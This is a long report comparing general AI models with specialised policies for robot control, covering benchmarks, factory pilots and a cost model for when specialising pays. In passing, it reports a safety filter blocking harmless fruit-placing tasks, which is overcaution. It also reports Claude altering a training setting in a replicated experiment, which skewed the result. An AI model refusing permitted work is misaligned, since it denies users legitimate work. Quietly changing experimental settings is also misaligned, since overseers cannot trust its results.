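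A policy that completes a mahjong set nine times out of ten has almost certainly learned that task or something very close to it. If so, these rows show that a much smaller model with enough relevant training can beat a general one at a fixed task by as much as 90 points, as the earlier sections would predict. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Astra also received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it, and the trained policies did not.

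Zhang and colleagues also tried giving Astra one example of the task. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when the example was described in words. They suggest that Astra may already have understood the tasks and lacked only precision, or that it may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. They stopped their tests on real robots early because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

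### Practice without retraining

Bagherieh and colleagues got better results on RoboDojo by letting the model learn from its attempts. They gave AMP1 a folder where it can save notes and code, which it reads at the start of every attempt. Opus 5.5 began at 26.4%, close to Astra's score.

For each task, the model practised in rounds of four attempts, each on a different layout. After a round, one copy of the model reviewed all the transcripts, was told which attempts had succeeded, and rewrote the folder. Practice ended after 48 attempts, or sooner if the model judged that it could do the task reliably. No one demonstrated the tasks, and the model's parameters never changed.

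In the mahjong task, for example, the robot has to take a tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row, the right way up. The instructions don't mention the tile's orientation. After the third round, the model compared a failed attempt with a successful one, enlarged the final images, and found that the red symbol was at the top in one and at the bottom in the other. It traced the difference to which end of the tile the gripper had picked up, and wrote down a rule. After one more round, it had also learned when to open the gripper. Success on unseen layouts rose from 10% to 100%.

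Across all 42 tasks, practice raised the success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%. Q0-Preview, the best entry on the leaderboard in early November, scored 68.9%. The 84.1% is somewhat inflated because the team ran the whole process five times for each task and kept the most successful version, so a task could use up to 240 practice attempts. The team did, though, choose between versions using layouts that were not in the final test.

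This is specialisation, even though nobody retrained the model. Each of the 42 folders is good for one task, much like the 30 fine-tuned copies of a model on Table30. The team also tried one shared folder, which the model updated as it attempted each task once in random order, and reached 57.6%. Sharing can't explain the whole gap between 84.1% and 57.6%, because the shared folder drew on only 42 attempts in total. Much of its content was useful across tasks, such as the robot's coordinate system and code for basic grasps. After the first ten tasks, success on the last 12 tasks in the sequence had risen from 24% to 47%.

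A folder is also easier to pass on than a set of retrained parameters. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% when it practised for itself and 42.7% when it used the folders that Opus 5.5 had written.

NVIDIA's ASPIRE is similar, but it prepares the control program in advance. A general AI model writes a program for a task, runs it, uses the recordings to work out why it failed, and revises it. Bagherieh and colleagues explain that on LIBERO-PRO, the finished program then runs without further changes from the model. A Chinese press report, 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), says that NVIDIA's team switched ASPIRE to Astra on the day of Astra's release, and that by the next morning it had succeeded in 99% of attempts across 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks.

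### How much depends on the model, and how much on the harness

Bagherieh and colleagues ran 13 general AI models on RoboLab with the same harness. Success rates ranged from 12.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, to 85.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 4.5, which is about a year old, reached 35.2%, and Opus 5.5 reached 82.8%. Several trained policies did better than Opus 4.5. On RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues found an even bigger difference between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. The ability to control robots this way is therefore new, and only some models have it.

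More reasoning raised every model's success rate, by 17.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 2.3 for Gemini, which already did well with little reasoning.

The Apple team also built a version of the harness with routines for picking up and placing objects. A model could request a ranked list of grasps and leave the rest to a motion planner. The six weakest models improved by up to 17.6 points, while the four strongest got worse by up to 7.5. A routine that retries after a slipped grasp returns only whether it eventually succeeded, so a strong model can't see what went wrong and correct it. Weak models lose the same information, but they benefit more from the routine's better grasps.

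From these tests, Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. That is true of the changes they made to their own harness, but their comparison with NVIDIA's *Astranomy* study suggests that the choice of harness can also make a large difference. *Astranomy* asks the model for one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code. With Astra, it reached 74.8% on RoboLab, compared with 51.0% for the best trained policy. With Opus 5.5, it reached 25.3% on a subset of 30 tasks, while AMP1 reached 84.7% on the same tasks with the same model.

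Astra's scores also vary with the set-up. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that it scored 57.1% on RoboLab with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget. A company that gets poor results from a general AI model on its robot may only have connected it badly. By mid-2026, before Astra, Anthropic's researchers had similarly found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller or used simple navigation tools.

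### A humanoid with two hands

Most of this evidence comes from tabletop arms with simple grippers. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported results for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

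The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three tasks, which were playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor belt. The cart task is the most like factory work, although ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

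The test ranks general AI models against one another, so it can't show whether a policy trained to load dishwashers would do better. A trained policy would probably be better at finger control. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra struggled to coordinate the contacts of several fingers when turning an object within a robot hand. When Astra shared control with a trained policy, it succeeded in five of ten attempts on DexJoCo, the simulated hand tasks on which small single-task policies had nearly matched π0.5.

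### OpenAI closes its robotics team

*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, *Fortune*, 13 November 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group and its applied robotics and hardware staff into its larger product organisation. OpenAI described the change as a way to speed up robotics. At the start of the year, its researchers expected to build robot models on Sora, its video generator, because generating realistic video requires modelling, to some extent, how objects move. Its general models, including Astra, later turned out to be able to control robots directly.

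Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI now seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more use of a general model, like writing software or doing legal work. The company was also under pressure to cut costs, and it had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because it lacked robot data. Its decision is a bet on how to build robots that can do many things, so it offers little evidence about which model performs best on a single task.

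General AI models may also be getting more specialised training. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies by how often they outscore one another on shared benchmarks, and in late November general AI models held the top two places. Across 21 general models, skill at coding predicted skill at controlling robots fairly well, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rated far higher than their coding scores would suggest. Playground believes that the laboratories have begun to tune these models for robots, though its data can't confirm this. If they have, the latest scores are partly due to robot training.

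### Speed, size, connections and factory data

Slowness is the most serious objection to using these models for a narrow, repetitive job. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute, and Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. AMP1 also can't respond to an object that slips while the arm is moving, and Bagherieh and colleagues tested it mostly on scenes where nothing else moves. The simulators in which these models score well pause while the model computes, which hides a delay that is obvious on real robots. Playground reports that the best general model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real-robot benchmark, and took about 30 minutes for each one it completed.

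Supporters reply that much of the thinking is avoidable. After two rounds of practice on RoboDojo, AMP1 could reuse its saved code and needed half as many model calls. A harness could also plan the next movement during the current one, or let a fast local program handle the corrections. Playground expects the 30 minutes to fall to about three within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, or to about 12 at the slower pace of the past two years. Both projections count only the time saved by failing less often, so faster models would shorten the time further. This could make general models practical for jobs that vary, but it may not be enough for a short fixed task. When AMP1 put the cube and the banana in the bowl, its movements alone took 44 seconds, so it would have been slower than both trained policies even with no thinking time.

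Size is also a problem, because a model like Astra is far too large to run on a robot. π0.5 has 3.3 billion parameters and fits on a modest graphics card. Newer trained policies need more memory. Lakeside and BiMind v0.5, the two trained policies that score best on RoboLab, take up about 30 gigabytes each, and FLUX 3 Action and Praxis-1 about 70. Smaller general models are improving as well. With AMP1's harness, the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 64.9% on RoboLab, more than any trained policy on the leaderboard, though Apple ran it on data-centre chips. A large model could also practise tasks and write notes for a smaller model to use in daily work. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 19.3% on RoboDojo with its own notes and 45.4% with those of Opus 5.5, still far below the 84.1% that Opus itself scored.

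A model in a distant data centre also needs a network connection. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, argues that the delays and the risk of losing the network are unacceptable in industry, and Shen expects robots to keep a small local model for when the connection fails. The provider can also interrupt the work. Google's safety filter blocked five of AMP1's 1,200 RoboLab attempts with Gemini, although the tasks were harmless, such as putting fruit on a plate. A company can avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own premises, or by having the general model write a program that then runs locally. It can also reduce its dependence on the remote model, though not end it, by sharing the work with a robot model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* tested an arrangement in which Astra corrected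 the target and set up the contact before π0.5 took over. Together they succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, and used 625 million tokens over 50 attempts, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra worked alone.

The last objection is that companies with robots on factory floors collect physical data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce, a point Russ Tedrake of MIT made in comments to *Fortune* that O’Shei summarises. AMP1's practice partly answers this, because it shows that a general model can gather local knowledge for itself. The model learned the rule about which way up to hold a mahjong tile, the kind of detail that no general dataset contains. However, it learned this in a simulator that reset the scene and judged every attempt automatically, and a factory would have to arrange both. Notes and code are also a poor way to record how hard to press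 a connector before it clicks. For skills like that, a policy that learns directly from the site's recordings probably keeps its advantage, and robots already at work produce more of those recordings every day.

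## What robots already at work show

Most robots already at work repeat a fixed series of movements that an engineer has programmed, and do not run on any of the four kinds of model compared so far. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, describes most robots as "pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive task sequences". A teleoperated robot is steered by a person from a distance. Google is promoting an alternative, but the description fits how factories have used robots for decades.

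The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. These totals do not separate robots that run a learned policy from those that follow a fixed program.

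An industrial robot's hardware can usually do many jobs, but its program limits it to one. The federation uses the standards body ISO's definition of an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The same arm might weld car doors one year and, with a new program, stack boxes the next. Such a program is even more specialised than a single-task policy, and it may be enough if identical parts always arrive in the same position. Learned policies become attractive when objects or positions vary, so companies mostly try them on jobs that fixed programs handle badly.

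### Amazon's warehouses

Scott Dresser, a vice-president at Amazon's robotics division, disclosed in October 2026 that the company had more than a million robots, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Most of them move shelves and goods. Only several thousand are arms that pick things up, although Amazon expects to more than double that number in 2026.

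Amazon's mobile robots have specialised bodies. The Robot Report describes Hercules, which lifts up to 567 kilograms of inventory, Titan, which carries twice as much, and Pegasus, which has a conveyor for single packages. Amazon coordinates these robots with DeepFleet, a model that predicts how they will interact on the warehouse floor, helps to assign their tasks and routes them around congestion. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* credits it with a 10% gain in efficiency. DeepFleet does only this one job and does not control an arm, although it is called a foundation model.

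Amazon's robotic arm Robin lifts parcels from a pile and must choose which to take first. A large parcel gives its suction cups more surface to hold, while the highest parcel may be easier to reach. Amazon trained a model on records of real picks to predict which attempt was most likely to succeed. 虎嗅网 reports that Robin succeeded in 93.73% of picks with this model, compared with 92.28% under the earlier strategy, which cuts failures per 1,000 picks from about 77 to 63. The result supports learning from a site's own data, but it doesn't show whether a narrow model outperforms a broad one, because both methods are specialised.

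Another arm, Vulcan, takes goods from shelf compartments that are too high or too low for people to reach comfortably. From January to March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 picks, or 90.9%. But that rate excludes the roughly 19.4% of requests that went to people because the robot couldn't find a workable plan. If Vulcan attempted all the other requests, it completed about 73% of the total (0.806 × 0.909). After a failed pick, the shelf may also have to be moved again so that a person can retrieve the item.

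Robots already at work use broader models where the goods they handle vary. Amazon's Sparrow arm consolidates leftover stock, and 虎嗅网 explains that a foundation model spares engineers from writing separate rules for each product. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, took a similar approach with PRIME-1, released in January 2025. It trained the model on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of its own robots' work in American warehouses. The images cover a broad range of packages, but the company uses the model for a narrow set of tasks, namely 3D perception, picking and quality control.

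Amazon's FAR-1, from December 2026, is a more ambitious attempt at breadth. It reportedly has 62 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as π0.5, and runs about 500 production robots. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that in Amazon's own evaluations, FAR-1 beat several generalist and specialist models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on some visual tasks. Amazon has therefore specialised the model for robotics in general rather than for one job. Better vision should help a robot find the right object, but these results don't show that it will pick the object up more reliably. Five hundred robots would be about 0.05% of Amazon's fleet, but a noticeable share of its robotic arms if all 500 are arms.

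In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms that combined three warehouse stations in one. Its body and jobs were specialised, but Greenawalt doesn't specify what kind of model chose its movements. Amazon used simulation to try out dozens of prototypes and took Blue Jay from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier systems. In tests at a site in South Carolina, it could pick, stow and consolidate about 75% of the item types Amazon stores.

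On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note to the same announcement saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but will continue to use the underlying technology. The company gives no reason, so the withdrawal is not evidence for or against specialised systems. The 75% figure measures the share of item types the robot could handle, not how often it handled them correctly.

### A humanoid on the Mercedes-Benz line

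Google DeepMind's clearest evidence from a factory came with Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA announced on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, a job called kitting. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the overall workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together, the two models had a success rate of 96%.

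The robot had a general-purpose body but did a narrow job, and its model began as a broad one. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, told reporters that a few weeks of post-training had markedly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped little when the model moved to the real line. The robot therefore seems to have run on a fine-tuned specialist, which makes the 96% poor evidence of what a broad model can do without further training.

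If the 96% success rate applies to each pick, the robot fails once in every 25 picks on average. At an invented pace of 30 seconds per pick, someone might have to step in every 12 or 13 minutes. Assuming that failures are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket kit without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). But the 96% could instead be the success rate for a whole kit, which for ten brackets would imply a success rate of about 99.6% per pick, or one failure in 250, under the same assumption.

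凤凰网 notes that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials the robot made or how fast the line was running. The number of trials affects how precisely the success rate is known. A robot that succeeds in 24 out of 25 trials scores 96%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99.9%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range narrows to between about 95% and 97%. The reports also omit how many times a person stepped in and whether a dropped bracket counted as a failure if the robot picked it up again. Google says the new model works 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor in laboratory tests, but a relative gain doesn't show whether the humanoid keeps up with a production line.

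Other car and electronics factories are running similar pilots. BMW Group presents the humanoids in its German production as a complement to existing automation. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, the company Humanoid tested a wheeled robot, although it also makes one with legs. Wheels make the body a little more specialised, since they suit a flat factory floor. The Next Web (2026) quotes an NVIDIA vice-president who described the trial as "paving the way" for humanoids that meet real production targets, but this is not evidence that the robot in the trial met them.

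### General models that write the program

A company can also use a general AI model to prepare a robot without using the model in the robot's daily work. NVIDIA's ASPIRE does this in simulation, and MicroFactory, an industrial automation start-up, has described doing it for a customer. MicroFactory's account is second-hand, reported in *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

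According to the article, agents built on Claude Opus and GPT-6 Astra interpret the goal, choose the control methods and write the code. Once the program works, it runs at a steady pace without the long pauses that slowed Apple's AMP1, because the general model is called only when something happens that the program doesn't cover. MicroFactory similarly recommends on its website generated programs for repetitive work such as plugging in connectors, and direct control by a general model for jobs that need continual reasoning, while acknowledging that the robot will be slower under direct control.

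Much of the specialisation is in the equipment around the robot rather than in the model. MicroFactory uses an ordinary robot arm but surrounds it with fixtures that separate parts, turn them over and let the arm take a new grip. It also bought an automatic screw feeder for about $300 instead of teaching the robot to pick loose screws from a pile. This equipment narrows the task the model has to solve, an approach conventional automation engineers have long used.

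MicroFactory's founder, Igor Kulakov, reported that the robot assembled electronics for an hour and a half without an error. How impressive that is depends on the number of operations, which the article does not give. If each took a minute, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 90 successes in a row; if each took ten seconds, there would be 540 successes, and the rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The run is promising for one customer's product, but it is far too short to show how well the system works with a worn fixture or a new batch of parts.

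General models can write robot programs, and they can also train policies. 钛媒体 describes how Poke & Wiggle, a company that tests robot models on real machines, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to connect, train and test Rho, a Microsoft VLA with about five billion parameters. By the next day, Rho poured screws successfully in 87% of attempts. In a separate experiment, ten attempts in a row failed. The agent traced the problem to code it had changed, restored the old version and restarted the test in under 35 minutes. These were laboratory trials, but they suggest that a company may not have to choose between a general model and a specialist, because the general model can produce the specialist.

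### Measuring throughput from outside

The Physical AI Leaderboard, or PhAIL, is meant to measure what a warehouse manager would want to know. *Introducing PhAIL*, from the robotics company Positronic, describes a test in which an operator puts items in one container and a robot arm moves them one by one to another. Every model uses the same arm, gripper and objects, and makes hundreds of runs. As in Toyota's trials, the operator doesn't know which model is running.

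*Introducing PhAIL* reports two main measures. *Units per hour* is throughput, and *mean time between failures or assists* is the average time the robot works before it fails or needs a person's help.

The first results were poor. Smith's *PhAIL*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that in spring 2026 the best model reached 5% of human throughput and needed help every four minutes. If a person moves 600 items an hour, the robot would move 30 and need help 15 times, or once every two items. A person who has to help that often could move the items faster by hand.

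Those results predate the general AI models that took the lead on several benchmarks from September onward, so they are a poor guide to the best robots available in December.

Averages like these can also hide differences between policies. Suppose one policy completes 60% of its picks within ten seconds and never completes the rest, while another completes none within ten seconds but 95% within thirty. The first is better if the line allows ten seconds per item, and the second is better if it allows thirty. A company therefore needs to know the whole spread of completion times and the pace of its own line.

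Positronic is independent of the companies that developed the leading VLAs, but it has a commercial interest in robot AI. Nebius, a founding partner in the leaderboard, describes Positronic's product as a platform for training and deploying any robot model on any robot. Positronic publishes every run with video, so outsiders can check the scoring. Another of its articles, *How do you know if you're making progress?*, raises the same concern about small samples as the Toyota team, and notes that a working line may repeat one operation a thousand times in a shift.

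PhAIL's launch results don't show whether specialists or generalists perform better. Positronic describes all four models it tested as VLAs, and it compared them mainly with a person. A picking system built for the same containers and objects might have done far better, and so might a simple program with a good camera.

### What has been specialised, and what nobody has compared

| Robot at work | Model or program | Body | Job |
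|---|---|---|---|
| Typical industrial robot | Fixed program | General-purpose arm | Fixed |
| Amazon's Robin | Trained to choose parcels | Arm with suction cups | Picking parcels from a pile |
| Ambi Robotics' sorters | Broad within parcel handling | Parcel-sorting machine | Sorting and checking parcels |
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Broad VLA with post-training | Humanoid | Kitting metal brackets |
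| MicroFactory's robot | Program written by general AI models | Ordinary arm with custom fixtures | Assembling one customer's product |

The job in every row of the table is narrow, but the models range from a fixed program to a VLA that Google tested on more than 200 tasks. A company's use of a broad model is therefore not evidence that the robot does a wide range of work. It also doesn't show that a broad model was the best choice, because a cheaper or faster specialist might have succeeded too.

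The choice of job strongly affects the results. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives scores for Gemini Robotics 2.5 on other tasks. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. A company that wanted to show the model at its best would be unlikely to choose sweeping. It is reasonable to give robots the work they are good at, but the success rate then reflects the match between robot and job as much as the model itself.

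Publishing only the best results can make a robot look better than it is, even when the jobs are equally hard. Suppose a company tries a robot on ten jobs, makes 50 attempts at each, and has a true success rate of 80% on all of them. By chance alone, the best of the ten results will be about 88% on average. If the company publishes only that result, it will overstate the robot's success rate by about eight percentage points on average. Companies may never report unsuccessful pilots, so the published record probably contains too many successes.

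None of the deployments described here directly compared specialised and general models on a real job. Amazon's figures for Robin come closest, but they compare two narrow ways of choosing a parcel. A factory could run the comparison by alternating a fine-tuned specialist, a general AI model and its existing system at one station, keeping the parts and the pace the same, and counting completed items and calls for help.

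Even a direct comparison can mislead if one side has a poor set-up. Poke & Wiggle asked Claude to repeat a published experiment on a new way for VLAs to represent movements. 钛媒体 reports that the new method succeeded in 45.3% of attempts and the standard one in 46.0%, so they seemed to perform about equally well. The researchers then noticed that Claude had widened the range of movements used to scale the training data. When the published setting was restored, the standard method fell to 32.0% while the new one again scored 45.3%, so the new method's advantage depended on that one setting.

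## What each approach costs, and when specialising pays

A company choosing a robot model for one job wants finished items at the lowest cost. Which model achieves that depends on a few quantities that the company can estimate for its own site:

cost per cycle = S/N + r + (1 − p) × F

- *S* is the set-up cost: engineering, fixtures, demonstrations, training and testing.
- *N* is the number of cycles the robot completes before the job ends or changes enough to need a new set-up.
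- *r* is the running cost of one cycle, including computing, electricity, licence fees and the robot's time.
- *p* is the success rate, and *F* is the cost of one failure, such as a damaged part or a few minutes of someone's time.

The formula assumes that a person finishes the job after each failure, so every cycle produces a good item. If failed items are lost, dividing the total by *p* gives the cost per successful cycle.

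Specialising tends to lower the failure rate. It also tends to lower the running cost, *r*, because a small model needs less computing power. It can shorten the cycle too, which lowers *r* further because each item takes up less of the robot's time. A generalist model lowers *S* for each new task, because its pretraining means it needs less data from the job itself.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A specialist model costs $60,000 to set up and $0.01 per cycle to run, while a broad model costs $5,000 to set up and $0.05 per cycle. The specialist costs $55,000 more at the start but saves $0.04 per cycle, so the two break even after 55,000 / 0.04 = 1,375,000 cycles. A robot that completes a cycle every 15 seconds, day and night, does 5,760 a day and reaches the break-even point in about 239 days.

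Now suppose the specialist succeeds in 99.9% of cycles and the broad model in 99%. If a failure costs $2, failures add 0.2 cents to each of the specialist's cycles and 2 cents to each of the broad model's. The specialist now saves 5.8 cents a cycle, and the break-even point falls to about 948,000 cycles, or 165 days. Costlier failures bring it down much further:

| Cost of one failure | Break-even, cycles | Break-even, days |
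|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,375,000 | 239 |
| $2 | 948,000 | 165 |
| $20 | 250,000 | 43 |
| $100 | 59,000 | 10 |

A difference of less than one percentage point in reliability can therefore matter more than the difference in running cost. Such a small difference is hard to measure, because a robot with a true success rate of 99% has about a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure.

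### What it costs to run a large model

The 5 cents a cycle could be far too high or far too low, depending on the kind of broad model the robot uses. For a robot foundation model like π0.5, a $2,000 graphics card that lasts three years at 5,760 cycles a day would add about 0.03 cents to each cycle, and electricity would add about the same. The rest of the 5 cents would have to come from a licence fee or slower work. If both models cost 1 cent a cycle to run, the specialist can recover its set-up cost only by failing less often. If each failure costs $2, that takes about 3.1 million cycles, or 530 days.

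General AI models are at the other extreme, with high running costs. GPT-6 Astra used about 22.6 million tokens per attempt when working alone in the study that also paired it with π0.5. Even at a hypothetical price of 20 cents per million tokens, each attempt would cost $4.52. A specialist that costs $55,000 more to set up would recover the difference after about 12,000 attempts.

Those tasks were unfamiliar, though, and a factory would not pay for the same reasoning thousands of times. If the model reuses code it saved during practice, or writes a program that runs without the model, most of the cost of using the model moves from *r* to *S*.

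The robot's time may cost more than the computing. In Apple's trials, π0.5 took 26 seconds to put a cube and a banana in a bowl, and AMP1 took 182. If a robot and its workstation cost $6 an hour, that time costs about 4 cents for π0.5 and 30 cents for AMP1, excluding token charges.

Engineers can avoid some of this cost by dividing the work between a slow model and a fast controller. 雷峰网's *这届 IROS 2026 上，具身学术与产业边界正在消融*, a Chinese trade report on the robotics conference IROS, reports that large models often take hundreds of milliseconds to respond, while robot control may need a thousand updates a second. One system at the conference, LITHE, lets a large model revise the fast controller while the robot keeps moving. LITHE runs on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small board that 雷峰网 prices at $250. That board could hardly run a large model, so the figure probably excludes the most expensive part, the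 hardware for the large model.

### What set-up costs

Companies publish success rates much more readily than set-up prices, but some executives have described where the money goes. *具身智能CEO们急了* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports a September discussion in Shanghai among the heads of six Chinese robotics companies. Zhu Xing, who runs Ant Group's robotics company, said that deploying its pharmacy robot in more shops was very expensive because the model didn't generalise well enough to handle the differences between them.

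This affects the formula through *N*. If a thousand workstations are identical, one $60,000 specialist can serve them all for $60 each, plus installation. But if a company's pharmacies differ slightly and each needs its own data and training, each has to recover the full cost from its own cycles, which can be ruinous.

Demonstrations may account for less of the total cost than their prominence in research suggests. Suppose each takes two minutes, including resetting the scene, and an operator and robot together cost $60 an hour. The 533 demonstrations of Toyota's bicycle-rotor task would then cost about $1,100. The 13,000 that Plus One Robotics used to train its parcel-moving models would cost $26,000 if people had recorded them all on real robots. Pretraining that cut the data requirement by two-thirds would save about $700 in Toyota's case and $17,000 in Plus One's. *From Generalists to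 Specialists*, a blog post from USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, argues that developers still need data from the exact scene and robot, because human videos and simulations rarely show the precise movements an unfamiliar task requires.

Fixtures, safety barriers and the connection to the rest of the line may cost the same whichever model the company chooses. These shared costs make each item more expensive but don't move the break-even point, because they add the same amount to both set-up costs.

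Developers of broad models aim to shrink that part. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* sets a target of at least 99% success from roughly one hour of robot data per task, and predicts that achieving this broadly would make the models commercially viable. The company has already reported 99% on several tasks. Whether 99% is enough depends on *F*. At 5,760 cycles a day, a robot with that success rate fails about 58 times. If each failure costs $2, the daily cost is $115, which many factories could accept. If each failure ruins a $50 part, the daily cost rises to $2,880.

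### When the product changes

The specialist in the example needs 165 days to pay for itself, so it never does if the product changes every three months. Over 90 days, the robot completes 518,400 cycles. Set-up, running and failures (at $2 each) cost about $66,200 in total with the specialist and $41,300 with the broad model. The specialist would be cheaper only if its set-up cost less than about $35,000.

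Fine-tuning offers a compromise. Suppose a fine-tuned specialist costs $20,000 to set up and $0.02 a cycle to run, and succeeds 99.7% of the time. These are the totals for a 360-day year:

| System | One product all year | New product every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist built from scratch | $84,900 | $264,900 |
| Fine-tuned specialist | $73,900 | $133,900 |
| Broad model | $150,200 | $165,200 |

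On these figures, the broad model is cheapest for jobs shorter than about 59 days, the fine-tuned specialist for jobs of about 59 to 496 days, and the specialist built from scratch for longer jobs. The exact thresholds mean little, but fine-tuning will be cheapest for some middle range of job lengths whenever it brings most of the savings of a specialist built from scratch for a modest share of the set-up cost.

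The experiments give little reason to expect a small policy trained from scratch to be more reliable than a fine-tuned one. The top row of the table is more realistic for a system with custom fixtures or a conventional program that handles identical parts.

The table also assumes that every system is ready on the day the product changes. Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime who now chairs a robotics firm, told the Shanghai meeting that robots on flexible production lines can't spend one or two months relearning each time the parts change. If the specialist in the example loses one month in three, its cost per cycle rises from 13 cents to 19. If it loses two, the cost rises to 36 cents, compared with 8 for a broad model that can start at once. The company would also need people to do the job during the delay. Preparing the new policy before the old product ends would avoid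 some of the delay, if the new parts are available early enough.

Manufacturing researchers were measuring how hard it is to change a system from one state to another long before robots learned from data. *The measurement of flexibility in manufacturing systems* proposes, among other measures, the effort the change requires and the resulting drop in performance. A broad model could do well on both measures, while a specialist may perform very badly until someone retrains it, as the tool-moving policies in *SimToolReal* did when given a new object.

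### How much flexibility a factory needs

A company can choose a middle ground between robots that do one job and robots that do everything. The best-known analysis of this middle ground is *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (1991), by William Jordan of General Motors and Stephen Graves of MIT. It examines how many different cars each plant should be able to build when nobody can predict which models will sell. Forecasts available at the time of the decision typically missed actual sales by about 40%. The main finding, which became widely known through the 1995 journal version, is that limited flexibility in the right places brings most of the benefit of total flexibility.

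Their simplest example has two plants, each able to build 100 cars, and two products. Demand for each product is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. If each plant builds only one product, expected sales are 167 cars, because one plant may be half idle while the other cannot meet demand. If both plants can build both products, expected sales rise to 178.

They then simulated ten plants and ten products. Each plant can build 100 cars, and demand for each product averages 100 with a standard deviation of 40. Capacity never changes, only the list of products that each plant can build:

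| Arrangement | Expected sales | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant builds one product | 853 | 0% |
| Each plant builds two, in five separate pairs | 896 | 43% |
| Each plant builds two, in one long chain | 950 | 96% |
| Every plant builds every product | 954 | 100% |

In the chain, plant 1 builds products A and J, plant 2 builds B and A, plant 3 builds C and B, and so on round to plant 10. If A sells well and G sells badly, the plants that build G can help meet demand for A without being able to build it. Each plant along the chain shifts a little of its production to the next product, until the spare capacity reaches A. In separate pairs, G's spare capacity can't reach A. Without the link between product J and plant 1, which closes the chain into a circle, expected sales are only 929.

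Jordan and Graves give a formula that explains the pattern. When total capacity equals total expected demand, expected sales are approximately

mμ − 0.4σ√(m²ρ + Km(1 − ρ))

where *m* is the number of products, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand for each, ρ is the correlation between the demand for any two products, and *K* is the number of separate chains. The term after the minus sign is the expected loss of sales. With independent demand (ρ = 0), it becomes 0.4σ√(Km). For the ten-plant example, that gives a loss of about 160 cars with ten separate plants, 113 with five pairs and 50 with a single chain, close to the simulated results. Pooling works because high demand for one product tends to offset low demand for another. If all products rise and fall together (ρ = 1), *K* drops out of the formula and flexibility gains nothing.

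In a case study based on General Motors plants and 16 vehicles, adding six links between plants and vehicles brought 94% of the benefit of adding all 110 possible links.

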